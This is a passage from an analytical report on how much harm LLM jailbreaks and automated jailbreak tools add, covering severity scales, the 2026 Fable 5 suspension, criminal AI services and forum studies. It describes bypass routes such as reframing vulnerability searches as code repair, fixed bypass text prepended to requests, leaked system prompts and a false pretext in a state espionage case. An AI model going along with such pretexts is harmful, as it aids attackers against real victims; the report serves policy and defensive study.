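The other reply to Yu and colleagues is that the harm a jailbreak adds depends on the model. An attacker who cannot jailbreak the strongest model will use a weaker one, so the jailbreak adds the difference in ability between the two. That difference is small for an average chatbot but can be large for a frontier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any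 other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) reports that Mythos could find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. In June 2026, attackers without access to that ability would mainly have had to rely on highly skilled human hackers.

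A new jailbreak adds much harm only if the model has no other easy jailbreak and no other available model would help an attacker about as well. The second condition rarely lasts, because open-weight models have not been far behind closed ones. An ability that only one guarded model has today will probably be available without safeguards fairly soon. Delaying attackers' access is still useful, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit.

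### Two scales for severity

Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of a jailbreak's scores on four axes:

- Capability gain, which is uplift under another name: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
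- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, gets zero.

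Assessors score capability gain first because a zero ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, since an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the good answers has gained less. For any jailbreak that provides some gain, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if the technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

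Anthropic applies the same reasoning to what Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. It wants its classifiers to block what it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It regards finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk. As those models improve, the same request can go from high-uplift to low-risk.

The estimate of how much harm a jailbreak adds depends heavily on which substitutes the model is compared with, so they need to be chosen carefully. Suppose three companies each release an equally capable model and attackers learn to jailbreak all three. Each company could score its own jailbreak at zero by pointing to the other two, even though none of the models would help attackers if all the safeguards held. A model should count as a substitute only if it will help the attacker, and the cleanest basis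 for comparison is the help it gives without a jailbreak. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product also has an interest in finding substitutes, because they lower the score.

CNAS proposes a scale for the US government to use instead. It has four axes (universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion) but no formula for combining them. Universality and diffusion resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. Depth, which Anthropic's scale does not measure separately, is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting help is, from minor or already available abilities to ones that could cause severe harm otherwise out of reach. This axis includes uplift, but the assessment does not automatically end if a jailbreak provides none.

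The main practical difference is who does the assessment. CNAS wants the government to reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry, which would give officials their own evidence of whether other models could serve as substitutes. The response would depend on the severity, ranging from a fix to identity checks or withdrawal of the model. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would reduce the harm even if the jailbreak kept working.

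### What an automated tool can change

Automation affects some of these axes much more than others.

| Scale | Axis | Can an automated tool raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | Only up to what the unguarded model offers beyond the substitutes |
| Anthropic | Breadth | Yes, by searching for a jailbreak that works on many requests |
| Anthropic | Ease of weaponization | Yes, by taking over the prompting and retrying |
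| Anthropic | Discoverability | Yes, especially if anyone can obtain the tool |
| CNAS | Universality | Yes, in the same way as breadth |
| CNAS | Depth | Partly, since long tasks are harder to jailbreak |
| CNAS | Unlocks | No, beyond giving fuller access to what the model can already do |
| CNAS | Diffusion | Yes, if the tool or its results spread |

Automation can change a jailbreak's discoverability the most. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, someone who has the program and an account exempt from bans can cheaply find the kind of universal jailbreak that human red teamers almost never found. Automation also increases the jailbreak's breadth, because the program searches for text that works on many requests.

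A jailbreak tool cannot raise the maximum capability an attacker can gain from a model, because it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks, such as chemistry, or remove the rival models the attacker could use instead. It can bring the attacker closer to that maximum by finding jailbreaks with a low jailbreak tax, meaning they do little to degrade the model's answers. But a tool with a lenient judge can have the opposite effect by selecting jailbreaks that produce poor answers.

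The danger of a jailbreak tool therefore depends mostly on the models it works against. Even the best tool finds only CJS-0 jailbreaks on a model that offers nothing beyond the free alternatives. If the same tool also works on a model with rare abilities, it can make a serious jailbreak broad and easy to carry out and repeat. A published tool can become more dangerous without any change to its code if a developer releases a much stronger model that it works on. It can also become harmless when developers fix the weakness it exploits.

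### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about uplift. Anthropic released the model on June 9. The Miami Herald cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

Katie Moussouris, an expert on the disclosure of software flaws, read that report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Since a model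 has to find a flaw before it can repair it, an attacker could use the same route to locate weaknesses. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). According to Anthropic, in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

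#### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Government officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official also accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. A source close to the company denied this and said the government had given Anthropic no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

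Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen the technique identify a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

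These accounts would put the jailbreak near opposite ends of Anthropic's scale. If other models give the same help freely, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though it was simple to find. If the technique gave access to everything Mythos can do, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth, and its simplicity would make it more serious. With a shared scale, the two sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed evidence to settle it.

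#### Weaker models and the same flaws

Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic. The company reported on June 30 that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

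About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they conceded that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but said that the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also named other models that could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do.

Anthropic had an interest in the result of its tests, and Moussouris reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. The comparison is also limited because the Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. The matching results show that the help in the Amazon report gave attackers no uplift, but they do not show how Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on difficult code with undiscovered flaws. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities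 unique to Mythos. Testing the jailbroken model on problems that only Mythos can solve would check this directly.

The government has published much less. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department. Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it had not needed their review.

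Just Security notes speculation that the order had other motives, linked to an earlier dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. However, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report for Reuters that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

Based on the public evidence, the third claim fails for this jailbreak. The claim would be much stronger for a jailbreak that reliably got Fable 5 to find flaws that other models can't find, or to combine them into complete attacks.

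#### The return and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity to it, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

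Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many, but *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an indirect measure from Mercor's own benchmarks. On a test of software engineering, the returned model solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt, down about 10 points from June. Almost all the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for building and connecting software fell by two points, and scores for professional office work barely changed. Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, which fits the pattern, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes to the model.

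Moussouris considers this a bad trade-off. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that debugging is the daily work of defence, and that attackers kept going because they could use GPT-5.5 and other capable models. If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking the technique took almost nothing away from attackers. Hindering everyone else, even slightly, is then hard to justify on security grounds, although the block may have been necessary to get the model back.

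Substitutes also limit how much defenders lose. Opus 4.8, which was among the models that found the flaws in the Amazon report, answers requests that the classifier blocks. Critics of the suspension argued both that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing special and that defenders badly needed it. Both can be true if Fable 5 is no better at finding simple flaws but noticeably better at the long work of diagnosing and repairing software. Mercor's results are consistent with this, since Fable 5 scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the software test even after its return.

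## Cybercrime

Since 2023, criminals have been paying for AI advertised as never refusing a request. This shows demand, but the case against automated jailbreak tools also depends on its second claim, that malicious people obtain and use the tools, and its fourth, that this leads to harm at scale. The evidence on cybercrime comes from criminals' advertisements, a lawsuit, conversations on hacking forums, and AI companies' records of accounts they have closed.

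### The market for AI that never refuses

A criminal who wants a model that will comply with harmful requests can rent a wrapper service, run an uncensored model, or buy stolen access to a legitimate account and jailbreak the model by hand.

WormGPT made the market for criminal AI chatbots famous. A 23-year-old Portuguese programmer launched it in 2023 as a chatbot that would write malicious software without ChatGPT's restrictions. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that customers tried to use it for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and that the programmer was adding restrictions by that August. The service closed the same month, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) by the security company Rapid7, but unrelated sellers kept using the name. Rapid7 found that the later versions share no code with the original and are often simple interfaces to commercial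 models such as xAI's Grok. One went on sale on BreachForums in February 2025. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes it as Grok with standing instructions to bypass its own safeguards. A newer version, WormGPT 4, costs $50 a month, according to *Hacking as a Prompt*.

FraudGPT went on sale in mid-2023 for a few hundred dollars a month. Rapid7 reports that most buyers use it to build fake login pages and write scam scripts, and that few use it to develop complex malware. FraudGPT, too, has become a wrapper around jailbroken commercial models.

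Ciancaglini and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, surveyed the criminal AI market at the end of 2025 for *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* and found no service running a model it had built itself. Training a competitive model takes enormous computing power and expertise, so exploiting a legitimate company's model is far cheaper. Sellers often hide that they do this. The operator of Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, claims to run an uncensored model on private hardware, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it passes requests to mainstream models such as Google's Gemini. They add that no uncensored model available for download is as powerful as the one behind Xanthorox, which gives criminals a reason to keep paying for jailbroken access.

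*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, from the security company ThreatDown, shows that Kriminal, a 2026 service, runs mainly on a jailbroken Grok, although its operators advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The website's code lists Grok as the main engine, and the service adds a fixed block of text to every request to get past the safeguards. It also offers a Claude model for long documents, though the code does not show how the operators get access to it. Paid plans run from $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal market, but the site claims only about 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures are right, users sent an average of eight messages each, and most did little more than try the service.

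Luciferus is an uncensored AI that buyers can use instead of jailbreaking a mainstream model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that a seller was offering it by subscription, and that the security company Sophos had found it could generate malware. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that such a service lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. The sales pitch suggests that some buyers will pay to avoid the trouble of jailbreaking.

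Stolen access is often the cheapest option. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a study of forum conversations, quotes a seller offering Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Criminals also trade API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the account holder's expense. According to Rapid7, free tools and stolen access remain the default at the lower end of the market. Thieves have begun to automate the theft of access, which is a different task from generating jailbreaks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

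#### Trim's attack platform

A Russian-speaking seller who calls himself Trim combined several of these products. According to *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), he first posted on a forum on March 13, 2026, and had a finished product on June 21. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the first post to March 31. In that first post, Trim explained six handwritten jailbreaks for Claude Opus, recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused, including an uncensored one on a server rented for $3 an hour, and said where to buy a Claude API key for $4.

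At that price, account bans are a weak deterrent. An attacker who went through six accounts before finding a jailbreak would pay $24 for the keys, if all the keys worked and the provider did not link the accounts.

Trim's product, AI Pentest Checker, looks for security holes in websites. It runs 14 ordinary scanning programs, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the most serious findings, and has another model write the report. Trim advertised a complete scan in under ten minutes. The scan is automated, but the jailbreak inside the product is a fixed text, which Trim said drew on leaked standing instructions for Claude Fable 5. Maor regards those instructions as the main mechanism that stops Fable 5 from helping criminals, but Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers, which the leak does not disable.

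Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, calls the platform "commercially deployed". However, Trim was giving free keys to the first 50 testers and still looking for partners to make money from it. Maor names no paying customers or victims. He also does not compare the platform's results with those of the 14 scanners on their own, so it is unclear how much the jailbroken model adds.

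#### How much of the market is a scam

Dupont and colleagues conclude that "a significant share" of the AI tools made for cybercrime are of low value or outright scams, but they give no percentage. The threads they studied mention 27 such products, 21 of them only once or twice. One forum user dismissed FraudGPT and the current WormGPT as scams, and others doubted that some advertised tools existed. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes a Sophos researcher who says that scammers often target beginners who want to become scammers.

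Advertised jailbreaks also warrant suspicion. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that a forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 a day after its release, and that others offered jailbreaks for Claude models on Telegram, but it calls all of these jailbreaks "alleged".

AI services sold to criminals can make money even when they work poorly. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of an academic study of these services, reports that one took in more than $28,000 in two months, although the services' output was mostly not very effective. Because criminals buy these services in the hope that they will work, sales figures overstate how many criminals AI helps.

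### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139 provides the most detailed public account of a business built on bypassing AI safeguards. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. It sued ten unnamed people that December. In February 2025 it named four of them as developers of the network's tools. They lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names.

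According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into the accounts. They then bypassed the safeguards and sold access. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that they also sold detailed instructions for producing illicit content. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. TechTarget reports that the defendants' own software, de3u, let users send requests to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. According to teiss, evidence suggested that the group had also targeted Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

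A court order let Microsoft disrupt the operation early in the case. Afterwards, suspected members emailed the company's lawyers to blame one another. This is Microsoft's account in a civil suit, although the company had access to its own logs and had to put its allegations before a court.

Storm-2139 supports part of the fourth claim. People bypassed safeguards, sold the result as a service, and harmed real victims. But the harm was image-based sexual abuse, which discussions of jailbreaks and cybercrime often leave out. The business also depended on stolen keys, which gave the network free access to models and meant the provider would first suspect an innocent customer.

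### Who gains from the claims

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal ends with an advertisement for a longer report, which tells readers they have six months to prepare. Maor calls Trim's story a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is beginning to follow, based on one seller and a forum reply confirming that the methods worked. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes criminal AI in 2026 as "operational". It covers MessiahGPT, a service that Paubox lists from $8 a month. Red Sky Alliance points out that Trellix reported no tests of the service's most dangerous advertised functions and no confirmed attacks using it.

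Security companies describe what a product is more reliably than how much damage it does. Anyone could check ThreatDown's reading of Kriminal's code, for example, but nobody can tell from the code how many people Kriminal's customers have robbed.

In August 2025, the security company ESET raised a premature alarm when it reported ransomware that used an AI model to write its own code. Two days later, researchers at New York University published a paper on an experimental program they had built. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that this program was the ransomware ESET had found. Dupont and colleagues describe another case, in which experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim, made in a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, that 80% of ransomware used AI.

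Criminal sellers benefit from alarm too, because frightening headlines give their products free publicity, but the coverage can also bring unwelcome attention. People who said they had developed one well-known criminal chatbot shut it down and complained about the press coverage, insisting that the chatbot was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

AI companies have mixed incentives. A company that reports closing accounts looks vigilant and makes its models look powerful, but it also admits that criminals found them useful. Academics can have a stake too. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) openly criticise the AI industry and what they see as hype about AI risk, so their finding that AI has changed little suits their argument. Their other main finding, that the industry's safeguards work, doesn't suit it, and they acknowledge that this may seem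 surprising in a critical paper. One of Dupont's co-authors works for Flare, which sells intelligence about criminal forums and supplied the study's data. The study's sceptical conclusions are more credible because they don't help Flare's sales.

### What criminals say to each other

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related words in a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. Some search words were as broad as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably have little to do with AI.

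Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model selected the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about using AI to write code. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the threads the language model selected, though longer and more relevant, would on their own have made AI coding look far more common than it was.

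#### Jailbreaks that last a week

Forum users discussed criminal chatbots a great deal, but mostly to ask for free access or speculate about the future. Those who had tried them often reported that the chatbots could not produce working code without expert help. Discussion of these chatbots declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024 they became frustrated with jailbreaking too, because jailbreaks were harder to find and usually stopped working after a few days or a week.

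Some users then moved to downloaded models, where jailbreaks do not expire. These models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work even when people can get around them. Each failed jailbreak takes time, and an operation that has to replace its jailbreak every week is hard to expand. Prices for sexual images also support this conclusion. In 2023 one seller charged $1 to make a fake nude picture from a photograph, and customers would have had little reason to pay if ordinary image generators had done it.

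Complaints about jailbreaks will be over-represented on open forums, which weakens the forums as evidence. Someone with a jailbreak that lasts for months has good reason to keep it private, since publicity would get it fixed. This bias matters less for assessing beginners, who depend on what others share.

#### Skill was not the main obstacle

AI helped people who could already program. They used it for routine work such as fixing errors, much as they had used search engines before. Such requests often need no jailbreak. Beginners benefited less because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong, and they usually did better with scripts someone else had written. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malicious code.

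They also argue that technical skill is a minor constraint in most cybercrime. Since the 2000s, specialists have sold malware, access to hacked computers and other components as services, so an offender who cannot build these can buy them. The offender still has to manage customers, turn stolen goods into cash and avoid the police, and a jailbreak that supplies code does little to help with those tasks.

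Beginners also valued the friendships and identity that came with learning to hack, which an AI tutor could not provide.

AI made more difference to businesses that already relied on cheap automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. One romance scammer described answering victims with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, a live deepfake video call. The work still took a lot of human effort. Some scammers also complained that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. Most users relied on mainstream products rather than tools built for crime.

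#### The view from the elite forums

The archive covers forums that anyone can join, which leaves out many of the most capable offenders. Dupont and colleagues' study partly fills this gap by including invitation-only communities such as Exploit.in and RAMP. The researchers used Flare's AI search tool to find discussions of the malicious use of AI between January and July 2025. It returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors.

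Misuse of legitimate products was the most frequent theme, accounting for 24.4% of the passages the researchers coded. Jailbreaking alone accounted for 12.8%, and users discussed which models were easiest to jailbreak. They considered DeepSeek permissive and Claude difficult. Another 17.6% expressed doubts or worries about AI. Some users thought the code it wrote was unreliable, and others warned that AI companies monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. A few feared that sellers of criminal chatbots had built in ways to steal from their customers.

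These offenders were more inventive than those in the Cambridge archive. They discussed automated scam calls with local accents, AI systems to negotiate with ransomware victims, and chatbots for rehearsing a deception before trying it on a company. One advertised a system that would phone victims and talk them into revealing security codes. Dupont and colleagues nevertheless judge that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that only a small core had real expertise. They saw more promise for AI in fraud than in malware.

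Some contributors to the threads studied may have been undercover analysts, and skilled criminals may have kept their best methods to themselves. The researchers also excluded threads about sexual images made without consent, which they considered peripheral to their question. Microsoft accuses Storm-2139 of running a business around such images, so the study probably understates the demand for bypassed safeguards.

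### What an AI company sees

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a more worrying picture. It covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques for attacking computer networks.

Most of the account holders (560, or 67.3%) used Claude to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware. Another 54 (6.5%) used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into, which is harder and has traditionally taken more expertise. Over the year, activity shifted towards the later stages of an attack. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a hacked system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's scoring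 system rated 33% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second.

The least skilled account holders used about 16 different techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI can now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves. The figures count only the techniques used, so they don't show whether the work succeeded.

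The most serious case was an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-sponsored group, which the company linked to China, used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, to try to break into organisations around the world. The group got past the safeguards by falsely presenting the work as a security company's defensive testing. Claude exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. Anthropic scored the operation 100, the maximum, even though it used only 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts. The operation stood out because the software around the model let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human help.

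Critics consider the operation less impressive than it sounds. Hughes and colleagues note that it used Claude mainly to coordinate ordinary open-source hacking tools, and cite a rebuttal pointing to a high failure rate. Dupont and colleagues, who call Anthropic's analysis thorough, add that Claude's false statements made the attackers less effective.

### How both pictures can be true

The forum studies describe cybercrime as barely changed by AI, while Anthropic describes attackers who are becoming more dangerous. Much of the difference comes from the periods they covered, the people they studied and the way they selected cases.

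| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | January to July 2025 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| People | Users of open forums | Users of open and closed forums | Users of Claude, including state-sponsored groups |
| Selection | Keyword search, then three samples | AI search, then choice by hand | Banned accounts with enough detail to analyse |
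| Evidence | What people wrote to each other | What people wrote to each other | What people asked Claude to do |

Timing matters because models improved quickly. The rise in risk that Anthropic reported came in the second half of its study period, roughly from September 2025. Dupont and colleagues had stopped collecting data by then, and the three-year sample used by Hughes and colleagues ends only a few months later. Neither forum study covers the much stronger models of 2026, so neither can show that criminals still get little from AI.

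Spy agencies also differ from ordinary criminals. A spy agency has the resources to build software around a model, can tolerate failures, and has no reason to discuss its work on a forum. Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against assuming that ordinary criminals want the same capabilities or could use them. Someone running spam websites may never ask Claude for anything that would get an account banned.

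The way accounts were selected probably widens the gap. Anthropic analysed only accounts that it had caught and that had left enough evidence for a thorough assessment. People who ask for a lot of help leave more evidence than someone who asks one question and gives up, so the users behind the 832 accounts are likely to be more active than the average offender. The share of higher-risk accounts could have risen because users became more dangerous, because detection improved, or because the mix of cases with enough detail changed.

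Some of the findings are consistent with each other. Most of the banned accounts used Claude for preparation such as writing malware, and the forum users who benefited most from AI were programmers who wanted help with code. The main disagreement is about beginners. Anthropic believes that AI now lets less skilled people carry out the later stages of an attack, while Hughes and colleagues found that it had barely helped novices. Comparing how often beginners' attacks succeed with and without a jailbroken model could settle this, but neither source measured success.

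Neither counted victims or losses. Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from the cryptocurrency-tracking company Chainalysis that AI makes online scams significantly larger and more profitable, though they ask for more data before calling this a general change. A larger scam does not necessarily involve a jailbreak, because a fraudster may ask for text that looks like an ordinary message.

For ordinary cybercrime up to the end of 2025, the fourth claim is therefore weak, because AI was helping criminals mostly with work that didn't require bypassing safeguards or that they could already do. The claim is stronger for sexual images and state espionage, where bypassed safeguards led to identifiable victims and real intrusion attempts. The evidence for 2026 points towards more serious misuse, but it comes mainly from companies with a commercial interest and rarely includes identifiable victims.

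### Automated jailbreak tools in actual crimes

No documented crime appears to have involved a tool that generates jailbreaks automatically. In the cases that researchers and companies have described in detail, offenders used simpler methods.

| Case | How the offenders got past the safeguards | What their software automated |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Stolen keys, and a tool for learning which phrases the filters flagged | Sending requests for images |
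| Kriminal | One fixed text added to every request | Reselling access to Grok |
| Trim | Handwritten bypasses | Scanning websites for security holes |
| November 2025 espionage | A false pretext | Most steps of the intrusions |
| LameHug | Fixed requests, with no jailbreak reported | Finding and stealing files |

In July 2025, Ukrainian state agencies received malware called LameHug. Ukraine's cybersecurity authority attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian hacking group. Once on a computer, LameHug used an AI model hosted online to write code that searched for information and sent it out. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect such malware to remain rare, because a provider that discovers the malware can cut off its access to the model by cancelling its key.

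The Storm-2139 case comes closest to involving an automated jailbreak tool. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the defendants used software to find out which phrases Microsoft and OpenAI flagged. An automated jailbreak tool also uses information about what a safeguard blocks, but it then writes the next attempt itself. The article doesn't suggest that the defendants' software did this, and a person could have read the results and reworded the requests by hand.

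The lack of cases is suggestive but not conclusive, because a finished jailbreak does not show whether a person or a program wrote it. A seller could find one with an automated tool and sell it without buyers or investigators knowing that a tool was used. Providers can detect this more easily because the search produces a series of failed attempts. However, Anthropic's analysis of the 832 accounts classifies what their owners did to computer networks and does not report how many of them used jailbreaks or where those jailbreaks came from.

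Criminals can obtain the tools, several of which are free to download. Dupont and colleagues found forum users sharing academic papers on new jailbreaking methods and discussing whether they would work for crime. The second claim also requires that criminals use the tools and prefer them to the alternatives, but there is no public evidence that they do. Fixed jailbreak prompts, stolen API keys and uncensored models have been cheap and good enough.

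This could change as safeguards improve. Forum users have complained since late 2024 about jailbreaks that expire within a week, a problem that an automated tool would solve. Sellers of wrapper services would probably be the first criminals to adopt one, because they could spread the cost of finding each new jailbreak over all their subscribers. The subscribers would need no skill and might never know that the seller had changed methods.

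## Disinformation

Disinformation is false content that someone creates or spreads to deceive people, while misinformation is false content that people spread by mistake. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) adds that when an AI model writes disinformation, the intent is that of the person using the model.

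Disinformation is hard for safeguards to catch because the purpose of a request is rarely clear from its text. A campaign volunteer and a foreign agent posing as a voter may ask for the same paragraph. An influence operation can also use accurate material and deceive people only about who is behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. Their posts appeared alongside links to genuine news stories.

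A disinformation campaign has to produce its material, distribute it and persuade the people who see it. A jailbreak could help with production if a model would otherwise refuse to write the text, and with persuasion if the campaign uses a chatbot to argue with people. Distribution depends mainly on accounts, followers and advertising, which a jailbreak does not supply.

### The GPT-2 forecast

Concern about machine-written disinformation is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in stages while researchers looked for signs of misuse. Two recent graduates published their own replica in August, and OpenAI released the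 full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI was right that propagandists would use language models, although they took several years to do so. The Next Web (2024) reported that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future believed the network was using OpenAI's technology. But withholding GPT-2 could only slow the production of text, and OpenAI's forecast did not settle whether people would read cheaply produced text or be persuaded by it.

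### How readily models write falsehoods

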